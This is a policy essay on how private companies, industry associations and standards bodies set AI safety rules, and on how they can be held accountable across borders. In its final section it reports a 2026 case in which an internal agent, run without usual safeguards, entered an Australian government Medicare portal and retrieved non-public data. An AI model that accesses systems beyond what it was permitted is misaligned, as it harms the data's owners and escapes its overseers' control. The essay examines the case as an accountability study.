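# Holding private bodies that set global AI safety norms to account

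## Who writes AI safety rules, and how the rules spread

AI safety rules govern how developers test an AI system for dangerous abilities, which protections they add before release, and when they hold a system back. Governments have written some of these rules, but much of the detail comes from private bodies: a few AI companies, the associations they fund, standards organisations led largely by industry, and outside groups that design the tests. A private rule-maker is a company, association or standards organisation outside government whose safety rules others follow or are affected by.

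Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it gives modest help to someone trying to grow a dangerous pathogen. The company's own rules allow release at that level, so it releases the model. If its judgement was wrong, the people who fall ill may live in a country where it has no office. They may never have used the product, and they had no part in deciding how much help was too much. They belong to the affected public, meaning the people whose important interests a rule changes, whether or not they are the rule-maker's customers or citizens of its country. Accountability is a relationship in which a power-holder must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it against a standard and impose a consequence. Voters have some version of that relationship with their government, but people with no ties to an AI company or its home country usually have none with the company.

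### Four kinds of private rule-maker

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, each publish a safety framework, which sets rules for testing dangerous capabilities and for the safeguards required at each level of capability. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. They work in much the same way. The company names a capability that worries it, such as expert help with a biological weapon, and describes a threshold at which that capability would become seriously dangerous. It then tests new models against the threshold. A model that reaches it needs stronger protection, such as filters that block certain requests or tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it turns inputs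 into outputs). The company itself writes the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the protection is good enough.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI. It treats these voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually operates on the most capable systems, but rates their institutional design the weakest of the six. The ratings are one analyst's judgment. California and the European Union have since given the frameworks some legal force, although companies still write most of the content.

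Industry associations write guidance for several companies at once. The Frontier Model Forum describes itself in *Our mission* as an industry-supported non-profit that identifies best practices and supports the development of standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body, which would work without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Some associations, such as the Partnership on AI, include civil society groups as well as technology companies.

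Formal standards organisations are older and slower. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that both are private institutions, but their members are national delegations with equal votes. The same paper describes the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which also writes AI standards, as less than truly international because its participants are disproportionately American. In Europe the equivalent bodies are CEN and CENELEC. (The International Telecommunication Union and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology do similar work, but they are public bodies.) So far these organisations have mostly standardised vocabulary and management processes. They have published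 little on when a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, is too dangerous to release. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years. They sell most of their standards, so people affected by a rule may have to pay to read it.

Private evaluators also shape AI safety rules. MLCommons, a consortium of companies, academics and others, publishes safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests for comparing models. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Neither can give developers orders, but once developers and journalists quote a test, its design starts to function as a rule. Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out in *Taking Standards Seriously* that a benchmark for bias contains a judgement about how much risk of discrimination is acceptable. A test for help with weapons contains a similar judgement, because somebody chose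 the questions and the pass mark.

### How a private rule gains reach

A developer's safety rules spread most simply when it offers one model over the internet in many countries, with the same safeguards or gaps everywhere. Other companies then build products on that model. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, describe how bias in an underlying model recurs in the systems that others build on it. A weak safeguard can spread in the same way. Developers could make different versions for different jurisdictions, which Mueller and Yoo note is easier with AI than with the internet's shared protocols, but a single version is cheaper.

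Rivals also copy each other. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. A company without one is now under pressure to explain why. Copying can spread lax rules as well as strict ones. If a leading developer loosens a threshold, its competitors have an excuse to loosen theirs.

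Purchasing is a third route. A large customer can refuse to buy from suppliers that lack a certificate, and suppliers then change their conduct to keep the contract. IEEE has written a standard, IEEE 3119, for organisations that procure AI systems. There is little evidence that buyers have much effect on AI safety. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and heard that companies had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, but that this was the exception. One reason was a surplus of overlapping documents from consortia and government institutes. Another difficulty they identify is that AI models serve so many industries that no small group of buyers dominates the market in the way a big retailer may dominate its suppliers. Interviews are about the best evidence available, because no public dataset records who adopts which standard.

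Private standards gain the most force through law. A legislature can name a standard in a statute, or a regulator can accept compliance with the standard as compliance with the law. Standards carry less force in court, where a company sued for negligence can cite its compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence that it took reasonable care. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, though with broad exceptions.

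### From company practice to statute: California's SB 53

California turned a company practice, writing safety frameworks, into a legal duty within about two years. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on the largest models, in 2024 and then convened a working group to design a policy. He signed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. In the opening findings of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lawmakers say the major developers had already made safety frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently.

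The statute covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework describing its approach to ten matters, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the handling of incidents. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

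But the statute sets no capability threshold or minimum safeguard of its own. A developer can meet its duty to comply by following a lax framework, and it breaks the law if it adopts a strict one and falls short, so even a careful company has some reason to promise less. A developer may also change its framework, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Within 30 days of a material change, the developer must publish the new text and a justification, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

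The first item on the same list of ten matters is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Guidance from other private rule-makers, such as industry associations, can therefore enter a document that the law requires without any legislator having read the guidance.

Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, seeking up to $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and members of the public may report them too. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public gets only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.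 People outside California benefit from being able to read the published frameworks, but the statute gives them no way to contest them. Newsom's signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, nonetheless presents the law as a blueprint for other states and a way to shape policy "beyond our borders".

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union instead set legal duties first and worked out the details later. Its AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks) to document them, and providers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out what counts as an adequate assessment,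 which the Act left open.

Independent experts, not companies, drafted the code under the European Commission's AI Office, with comments from about a thousand participants. But its safety chapter centres on the companies' own frameworks. Each signatory with a systemic-risk model adopts a safety and security framework, sets out the levels of risk it will accept, and tests the model against them. It must also report to the AI Office.

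Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Signatories gain a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission by other means. The Act's duties apply to both, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The important difference from California is that a European regulator can object that a framework is too weak to reduce the risk, even if the company has followed it in full.

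Roberts and Ziosi explain that formal standards from CEN and CENELEC will create a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, so authorities will treat a company that follows them as compliant unless there is reason to think otherwise. Many of these standards derive from ISO/IEC texts. A document that began in a private international committee can therefore become the easiest way to comply with European law, including for a company in Japan or Brazil that wants to sell in Europe.

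### The case for private rules

Mueller and Yoo make the fullest argument for relying mostly on private standards for AI safety. They compare these standards with other imperfect institutions, and they think critics tend to judge private standards against a perfect regulator that does not exist.

Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards bodies have more expertise than governments, move faster, and reach more countries. The people who build AI systems see the failures first, and governments struggle to hire them because salaries for new PhDs in the field can reach $800,000. European officials spent over a year on a draft AI Act that assumed each system would have a single use, and lawmakers had to overhaul it after ChatGPT appeared. A standards body can convene a group without waiting for legal authority, and can drop an approach that fails. A statute generally applies only within its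 own jurisdiction, while companies anywhere can adopt a standard, so they don't have to build a separate product for each market. Mueller and Yoo would leave government the jobs they think it does better, such as punishing firms that falsely claim to follow a standard.

They admit that standards are voluntary, that companies may seek out the most lenient venue, and that large firms can afford to participate far more than civil society groups can. But they reply that the threat of regulation, lawsuits and public anger will keep companies honest enough.

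The argument about expertise seems right to me as far as the facts of who knows what are concerned.

It is harder to credit all private bodies with speed. ISO's five-year cycle is not fast, and Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional bodies should keep to well-established problems and leave the newest technical questions to faster partners. The faster rule-makers are mainly companies and their associations. Mueller and Yoo's argument does not clearly apply to them, because it rests on standards that emerge from open processes with many kinds of participant. A framework that one company writes for itself does not come from such a process.

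Their historical examples also make the argument look stronger than it is. Wi-Fi and the web's protocols spread because each adopter gained from using what everybody else used, whereas a safety rule mostly protects other people at the adopter's expense. Roberts and Ziosi report that standards of this sort typically need pressure from regulators or customers, or a reputational incentive, and Mueller and Yoo concede that some AI standards will impose costs without an immediate benefit to the firm.

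### Setting, obeying and checking

People conflate three activities when they talk about a company's "safety rules". Setting a rule means choosing the threshold and the safeguard. Obeying it means doing what it requires when a particular model is ready for release. Checking means finding out whether the company obeyed and whether the safeguard works. A different body can do each. For example, ISO writes management standards, companies follow them, and separate certification firms inspect the companies.

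A private rule-maker can therefore be held to account for one activity, such as following its rules, but not for others, such as writing them. In the pathogen example, the company followed its own rules. An investigation into whether it complied would clear it, but that would not help the people who fell ill, because they object to where the company set the threshold. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue a developer that violates its own framework but cannot rewrite a weak one. The European Commission can also challenge a framework's content.

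California's rules on outside evaluation require little more than disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in assessing it. It can lawfully report that none did, unless its own framework commits it to more.

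## What it means to hold a private rule-maker to account

When a developer discloses that no outside evaluator examined its model, the public learns something about its conduct. Whether the disclosure makes the developer accountable depends on what readers can do in response.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives an influential definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what it did. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, a regulator or a professional body, can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Such a forum is also called an accountability holder, meaning the person or body entitled to demand the explanation and impose the consequences.

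Suppose a regulator asks a developer why it released a model that gives some help with growing a pathogen. The company hands over its test results and its reasons. The regulator then asks why the company trusted those tests and whether the testers had enough time. Finally, the regulator reaches a judgement, which may bring a fine. Bovens argues that this counts as accountability only if the regulator is able to punish the company, even if it chooses not to, because otherwise the company is just releasing information as it pleases. Some scholars would count the reporting and the debate alone as accountability.

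The consequence can be informal. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism. Bad publicity ruined her public image and career. The consequence can also come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, may expose a failure and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

Accountability works mostly after the fact. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) illustrates this with the US Constitution, in which a president's veto is part of a system of checks and balances, whereas impeachment holds an official to account for past conduct. Bovens makes a less sharp distinction and includes a forum's veto among the possible consequences. The timing matters a good deal for AI safety. Fear of a later penalty may make a company careful beforehand, but the threat of a bigger fine adds little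 if a disaster would bankrupt the company anyway.

### A standard, information and a sanction

Koenig-Archibugi (2016), in *Accountability*, adds to Bovens's definition the requirement that both sides know in advance the standard by which the forum will judge the actor. He takes this requirement from the political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane. Accountability then has three necessary parts: a standard for the actor to meet, information about whether it met the standard, and a sanction if it did not.

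Accountability requires a clear standard. If a developer promises to release only models whose risk is "acceptable" but never says what that means, no test result could show that it broke the promise. If a government punished it anyway, the company could fairly call the punishment arbitrary.

If the developer names a precise threshold but keeps its test results secret, a regulator with the power to fine it would lack the information to know when to use that power. Information can also reach one accountability holder but not another. For example, California's incident reports go to a state office but not, in full, to the public.

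Without a sanction, the company can ignore people who see the breach and complain about it. Keohane (2003), in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, gives the extreme case of Stalin, who was on paper an agent of the Supreme Soviet, though a member who demanded an explanation from him would soon have been killed. Keohane argues that a power-holder who cannot be punished has no need to explain itself, so when there is no sanction, information tends to disappear too.

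In practice, accountability is usually a matter of degree. Keohane notes that an accountability holder may not know what to ask, may not get everything it asks for, and may impose sanctions that change nothing. Sanctions can also hurt whoever imposes them. A government that relies on a developer's model would disrupt its own work by banning it.

A company that writes its own standard can formally have all three parts of accountability and still choose a standard that is easy to meet. Grant and Keohane therefore also require that people generally recognise both the standard and the accountability holder's authority as legitimate. The standard can come from outside the company, and it need not be law. Activists who attacked Nike in the late 1990s over its contractors' sweatshops judged the company by widely shared ideas about how to treat workers, though it had not necessarily broken any law.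 The people who fell ill in the pathogen example could likewise appeal to a norm against exposing strangers to deadly risks, even though the company followed its framework. But such a norm is vague about how much risk is too much, and Grant and Keohane expect standards without legal force to work mainly through reputation and peer pressure.

### Transparency, liability and other near-synonyms

Bovens complains that "accountability" has become a dustbin for good intentions. Several of the ideas that people throw into it are worth keeping apart.

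Transparency means making information available, whether or not anyone in particular examines it. A developer that posts its safety tests online is transparent even if nobody has the standing to question it about them. Responsibility is a duty, or a sense of duty. A chief executive who delays a model's release because he worries about misuse acts responsibly, whether or not anyone could have held him to account for releasing it.

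Legal liability, meaning exposure to a penalty or a claim for damages, is one route to accountability. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed standards. But liability covers only what the law requires. A developer with a lax framework can comply with California's law, though its customers can still demand that it defend the framework.

Responsiveness means attending to what people want. A developer might survey its users about which requests its model should refuse, then adopt the most popular answer. Bovens treats such consultation as an input to a decision. The users cannot demand reasons afterwards, and nothing happens to the company if it ignores the next survey.

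Legitimacy concerns the right to hold power in the first place. A developer could answer fully to its investors and to American courts, and people in Kenya could still deny that it had any right to decide how much pathogen risk they should bear. Legitimate power can also be unaccountable by design. Keohane's example is the US Supreme Court, which can strike down a popular law without answering to the public.

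### Those who grant the power and those who live with it

Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of accountability by who is entitled to judge the power-holder. In the participation model, the people affected by its decisions judge it, because nobody knows or cares about their interests as much as they do and because people deserve an equal say in collective decisions. In the delegation model, those who entrusted the power-holder with its power judge it. Under this model, power is legitimate only if someone consented to hand it over, and only while it serves the purpose they had in mind.

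Power can be delegated to an agent or a trustee. An agent must do what its principal wants, as an employee does for an employer. A trustee has discretion and fails only if it exceeds its authority or betrays the purpose of its office. A judge, for example, does not fail as a trustee by making an unpopular ruling.

In a democracy the two models rarely conflict, because voters both grant the power and live under the decisions. At the World Bank, these are different groups. Governments created and fund the Bank, and the main financial powers control its board, but its policies fall most heavily on poor people. When Joseph Stiglitz, its chief economist, badly antagonised the US government, he had to resign, which Grant and Keohane call the proper result under the delegation model. A bank that answered to poor people would behave differently from one that answers to the US Treasury Secretary.

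A private company separates the two groups even further. Its managers hold power delegated by shareholders, who share an interest in profit. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when the firm gains at outsiders' expense. If releasing the AI model in the pathogen example made money and the shareholders approved, the company did nothing wrong under the delegation model. Under the participation model, the people who fell ill have a claim, but no vote, shares or contract with which to press it. States authorised the World Bank to act internationally, but no body even remotely representative of the world's population authorised an AI company to do so.

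Industry associations get their power from the same companies that their safety guidance is supposed to restrain, so making an association more accountable to its members could easily weaken its guidance. ISO is closer to the World Bank because national delegations vote on its standards, although a delegation led by industry may not represent its country's public.

Grant and Keohane conclude that an effective system needs elements of both models. Anyone who wants to add participation must first decide who counts as affected, which is hard.

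### Seven ways to impose a cost

Grant and Keohane identify seven accountability mechanisms in world politics. They had states, international organisations and ordinary firms in mind, but each mechanism has a counterpart for an AI developer.

| Mechanism | Who holds it over an AI developer | Sanction | Can the affected public use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The board over executives, and executives over staff | Dismissal, lost pay or promotion | No |
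| Supervisory | A regulator such as the European Commission, or a parent company | Fines, objections to a weak framework, loss of office | Only through a government that will act for them |
| Fiscal | A funder that pays in stages (for an association, its member companies) | Withholding money | No |
| Legal | Courts, when prosecutors, regulators or injured people bring a case | Civil penalties, damages | Sometimes, if a court will hear them |
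| Market | Shareholders, lenders and customers | Dearer capital, lost sales | Only if they invest or buy |
| Peer | Other developers, evaluators and standards committees | Refusal to cooperate or share information | No |
| Public reputational | Journalists, campaigners and the general public | Lost prestige and trust | Yes, if enough people listen |

The first four rest mainly on delegation and the last three on participation, though only in a loose sense. Investors and customers participate in market accountability, while the participants in peer accountability are other organisations in the same business, which may share the developer's assumptions about risk.

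Grant and Keohane found in 2005 that, at the global level, only the market and their reputation constrained firms, and that these constrained well-known consumer brands more than anonymous companies. A developer with a famous chatbot therefore has more to lose than one whose model runs unseen inside another company's product. The European AI Act has since given a regulator legal power over foreign companies that sell in Europe, but it does nothing comparable for people in countries without such a regulator.

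Even where the mechanisms work, they work haphazardly. The abuses that reach the news are not necessarily the worst ones, and bad publicity can have perverse effects. Grant and Keohane think that criticism of the World Bank's big dams made it reluctant to build even the beneficial ones. Similarly, a developer that draws heavy criticism for publishing an alarming test result might run fewer tests.

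It can also be hard to tell who should answer, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He writes that an organisation's conduct often results from "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". In the pathogen example, an industry association may have suggested the threshold, an outside evaluator may have designed the test, a committee may have accepted the result, and another company may have built the product that the attacker used. A forum can hold the company liable as a whole, which avoids sorting out who did what. It can make the chief executive answer for everyone, or pick out any member of the group, though Bovens doubts that the latter is usually fair. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is the fairest method but needs the most information. Under any of these strategies, the forum can hold the association that suggested the threshold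 to account only if it has power over the association too.

### Acting for people who cannot act

Most people affected by a developer's safety rules are much weaker than the developer. Rubenstein (2007), in *Accountability in an Unequal World*, starts from this kind of inequality. On the standard model, holding someone to account includes punishing them when they fail in their obligations without an excuse. The weak cannot punish the strong, and since inequality will not vanish soon, Rubenstein proposes a second-best arrangement called surrogate accountability, in which a third party holds the power-holder to account in place of the people wronged. She argues that this can supply some of the benefits of standard accountability but is usually still inferior. For example, a newspaper that exposes a reckless release may force the developer to change course, but the exposure does not let the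 people at risk decide what to demand.

*Accountability-by-proxy in transnational non-state governance* (Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald, 2013) examines private schemes for labour standards. Consumers and activists, mostly in rich countries, hold the managers of these schemes to account on behalf of workers in poorer countries, who do not always welcome the results.

*Does it matter if beneficiaries participate in transnational non-state regulation?* (2016), also by Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald, describes Rugmark, a scheme against child labour in the carpet industries of India, Pakistan and Nepal. Families had no clear way to influence it. Parents in India's carpet belt wanted free schools where teachers turned up and did not discriminate by caste. Many were sceptical of inspections and of the ban on child labour itself. Rugmark India spent about half its licence income on monitoring and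 administration, and the rest on social programmes such as schools. The researchers think the families would probably have spent much more on schooling and on replacing lost income. This is a guess, and the parents were themselves speaking for their children, whose interests may have differed. But it suggests that a well-meaning proxy's priorities can differ from those of the people it represents.

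Their evidence from factories is more direct. The Fair Labor Association, whose member companies pay for much of its monitoring, recorded the results of 805 factory audits between 2002 and 2010. Only 5 per cent of the violations its auditors found concerned freedom of association, mainly the right to organise, compared with a third of those in complaints the association received from outside. The Worker Rights Consortium, which encourages workers to complain and then investigates, was six times more likely to find such violations. Some of that gap must come from selection, because an investigator who follows complaints visits factories where workers have already reported problems. Even so, the auditors were missing something that mattered to workers, and people who act for the public on AI safety could have similar blind spots.

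An obvious objection is that nobody holds the proxy to account. Grant and Keohane observe that few non-governmental organisations have clear procedures for answering to anyone except their donors and members. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dump its Brent Spar rig in the North Sea, claiming that it held 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign seriously harmed Shell before Greenpeace admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount. An independent certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's figures. Another expert organisation had therefore checked Greenpeace's claim, but the public for whom Greenpeace claimed to speak had no formal part in the process.

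*The Economist* raised the objection by asking, "Who elected Oxfam?" In a later article, *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, Rubenstein argues that the danger is that such groups misuse their power, and that their lack of an election is beside the point. Her opening example is a 2010 US law that required companies to show that their minerals had not contributed to conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. An American and a British organisation led the campaign for the law, and Congolese miners had elected neither. *Self-Authorized Representatives* makes a related defence of figures such as the musician Bono, who claims to represent Africans on debt and AIDS. It argues that such people may raise perspectives that those in power would not otherwise hear.

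Proxies should be limited in light of this objection but still used, because without them the affected public would often have nobody to act for it. The objection matters more when the proxy has more power. A research group that publishes criticism of a developer's threshold has limited power, and the developer can reply. *Guarding the guards* describes a stronger arrangement for international organisations, in which third parties set the human rights standards, review conduct against them and impose the sanctions. A group with that much power over AI developers would be close to a private rule-maker itself, so the people it acts for would need some way to correct it. Fairtrade International, which certifies goods from small producers, gives producers' delegates four of the 13 seats on its board. According to Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald, having producers on the board was crucial in winning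 a higher minimum price for coffee over the initial opposition of some managers in consuming countries.

### A full report that nobody can act on

Suppose a developer publishes everything, including the tests that went badly, its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, and its reasons for releasing the model anyway. The report shows that the model crossed a clear threshold in the developer's own framework. No regulator has authority over the release, no court will hear a claim, and the company's customers are content.

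This company has a standard, has supplied excellent information, and has explained and justified its conduct. But it addressed the explanation to nobody in particular, nobody can make it answer questions, and it will face no consequences. Under Bovens's definition, it is transparent but unaccountable, and would remain so even if it published a longer report.

A small change in the facts would make the company accountable. If one large customer could cancel its contract over the report, the company would be accountable to that customer, though only for the risks the customer cares about. If a regulator could fine the company, it would be accountable to the regulator. The people who might fall ill would still depend on the customer or the regulator to act for them.

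Bovens allows informal consequences, which complicates the example. Journalists could embarrass the company, and some of its staff might leave. Keohane accepts that almost every organisation is accountable to some extent in this loose sense. Calling a developer accountable therefore means very little until someone specifies to whom, for what, and how severe the consequences of a bad answer would be.

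Publication can also affect conduct before any reader acts. Bovens notes that school inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain put their reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that many parents used the reports to complain or to move their children, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. But outside inspectors wrote those reports. A developer that writes its own report chooses what to test and how to describe the results, so it has less reason to fear what readers will find.

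## Which publics are entitled to an answer

The argument that private rule-makers must answer to the affected public, wherever they live, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A body with power over people's important interests must answer to those people for how it uses that power.
2. Private AI safety rules give their makers such power.
3. The existing routes, mainly markets and the law of the rule-maker's home state, do not reach many of the people affected.
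4. Private rule-makers therefore owe those people some further accountability.

The conclusion is only that these bodies should be accountable, not that the world should vote on safety rules. A 2026 breach of an Australian government website is a test case for each premise.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was using an internal agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, to research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance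 scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. About four weeks later, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff did not see the message until the following afternoon. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

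The known damage was small. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), the health data consisted of aggregate statistics, and the agent also copied some internal files. But by September, at least four cases of access to Australian government sites had come to light, including this one.

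At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and conceded that the company's response had fallen short. He said that OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another improper entry within 48 hours. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of its own records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that for the time being they decided for themselves whether to notify anyone.

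### Being affected and being subject

The first premise resembles what political theorists call the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Erman and Furendal give the usual democratic version in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, in which the people affected have a direct or indirect say on equal terms. The principle is most appealing when harm crosses a border. If a town votes to empty its sewage into a river, people who drink the water downstream in another country have at least as much at stake as the voters, and it seems arbitrary to ignore them because of where they live.

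But being affected by a decision can't be enough to entitle someone to an answer. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband matters enormously to the three she turns down, yet none of them has a right to vote on it. The suitors never had a claim to marry her, whereas people do have a claim against strangers who expose them to a serious risk of death. The premise should therefore cover only interests that others have a duty to respect, such as life, health and privacy. A developer whose lax threshold could start an epidemic owes an explanation to the people who might catch the disease, but it owes none to a competitor ruined by its better chatbot.

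In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin raises a harder problem for the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Whom a decision affects depends on what is chosen, which depends on who gets to decide. If a developer picks a strict threshold for help with pathogens, perhaps nobody falls ill, but a lax one might harm thousands. The developer has to choose whom to consult before it knows the outcome. Goodin concludes that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible choice could affect, which would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything.

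Rules on pathogens could affect nearly everyone, because an engineered disease could spread anywhere. A worldwide vote on them is impractical. Goodin considers substitutes, such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate those it harms. Answering everyone is much easier than giving everyone a vote, since one published explanation, and one forum that can question it, could serve people in every country.

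People's claims can also differ in strength. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. On this view, Services Australia and the people whose data it holds had a strong claim to prompt notice of the breach. Someone in Norway, whose government runs websites that an agent could enter, has a weaker claim, perhaps only to learn what went wrong. This doesn't settle exactly who is entitled to an answer, but a developer can still work out whom to tell first.

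The narrower all-subjected principle gives a say only to people bound by a body's rules, which are usually backed by some force. It includes a foreigner who lives in a country and must obey its laws, but not someone abroad who breathes its pollution. The principle's defenders argue that a law needs a special justification because people must obey it or be punished, which is not true of pollution, even though pollution may do more harm.

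The two principles give different results for a developer's safety rules:

| Person or group | All-affected | All-subjected |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Included | Included, because the rules direct their work |
| A user of its chatbot | Included | Included as far as the terms of use go |
| A company that builds on its model | Included | Included as far as its contract goes |
| Someone with no account who could catch an engineered disease | Included | Left out |
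| An Australian whose records a government agency holds | Included, if a breach could expose them | Left out |
| A competitor that loses sales | Included, unless only important interests count | Left out |

A safety framework mostly binds the company that wrote it. Even in California, where the law now makes large developers follow their own frameworks, those frameworks do not bind the people whom the developers' models might harm. The all-subjected principle, which gives a say to those bound by a rule, is therefore a poor test of who is entitled to an answer, though it may be the right test of who should vote on a country's laws. Under this principle, a company could expose the whole world to a risk and still owe outsiders nothing, as long as it gave them no orders.

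### Product design and consent

A company might deny the second premise by saying that it only designs a product and doesn't rule anyone, so a safety threshold is a design choice, like the thickness of a brake disc. Abiri (2026) argues instead, in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, that companies are governing when they set and enforce rules about speech, visibility and opportunity, whatever they call it. Abiri relies heavily on social media, where a platform's rules apply directly to its users. The comparison is looser for a pathogen threshold, which doesn't bind anyone outside the company.

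It is better to accept the comparison between AI safety rules and brakes. A car's design affects how much risk pedestrians bear, so carmakers face safety regulations, recalls and lawsuits, including from people who never bought a car. If safety rules are product design, the private bodies that write them should expect similar treatment.

The agent in the Australian case was an internal OpenAI system, not a released product. OpenAI chose how closely to watch it on the open internet and when to tell the owner of a website that it had got in. It is unclear whether the breach came from a weak rule or from a failure to follow a good one, but the choice about notification is easier to judge. For about four weeks OpenAI knew of a security flaw in a government health website while the government, as far as the tabled documents show, did not. Because OpenAI could decide how long that would last, it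 had power over an important interest, even though the harm turned out to be slight.

British MPs found that developers have similar discretion over releasing models. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that developers assured MPs they would not release unsafe models, but that MPs also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, the first being that nobody has defined the harms and the acceptable risks.

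Another possible defence is that users consent to a developer's terms. This has some force for a large business that negotiates its own contract, but less for an ordinary user, who can't change the terms and probably won't find in them how much pathogen risk the developer tolerates. Even perfect consent would cover only the person who gave it. An Australian who has a Medicare card has not, by having one, agreed to anything with OpenAI. Abiri cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who makes the related point that fair procedures such as appeals may improve a company's decisions, but the company's authority still does not come from the consent of the people it governs.

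### People whom markets and governments miss

Markets protect people who can take their money elsewhere and know they have a reason to. The Australian government learned of the breach almost three months late, so customers had little chance to react sooner. Most people who depend on Medicare also had no contract with OpenAI to cancel.

The law of California, the developer's home state, did little better. Even if this breach had counted as a critical safety incident under that law, the report would have gone to a California state office. Australia also had its own laws, and several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. When reporters asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether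 OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

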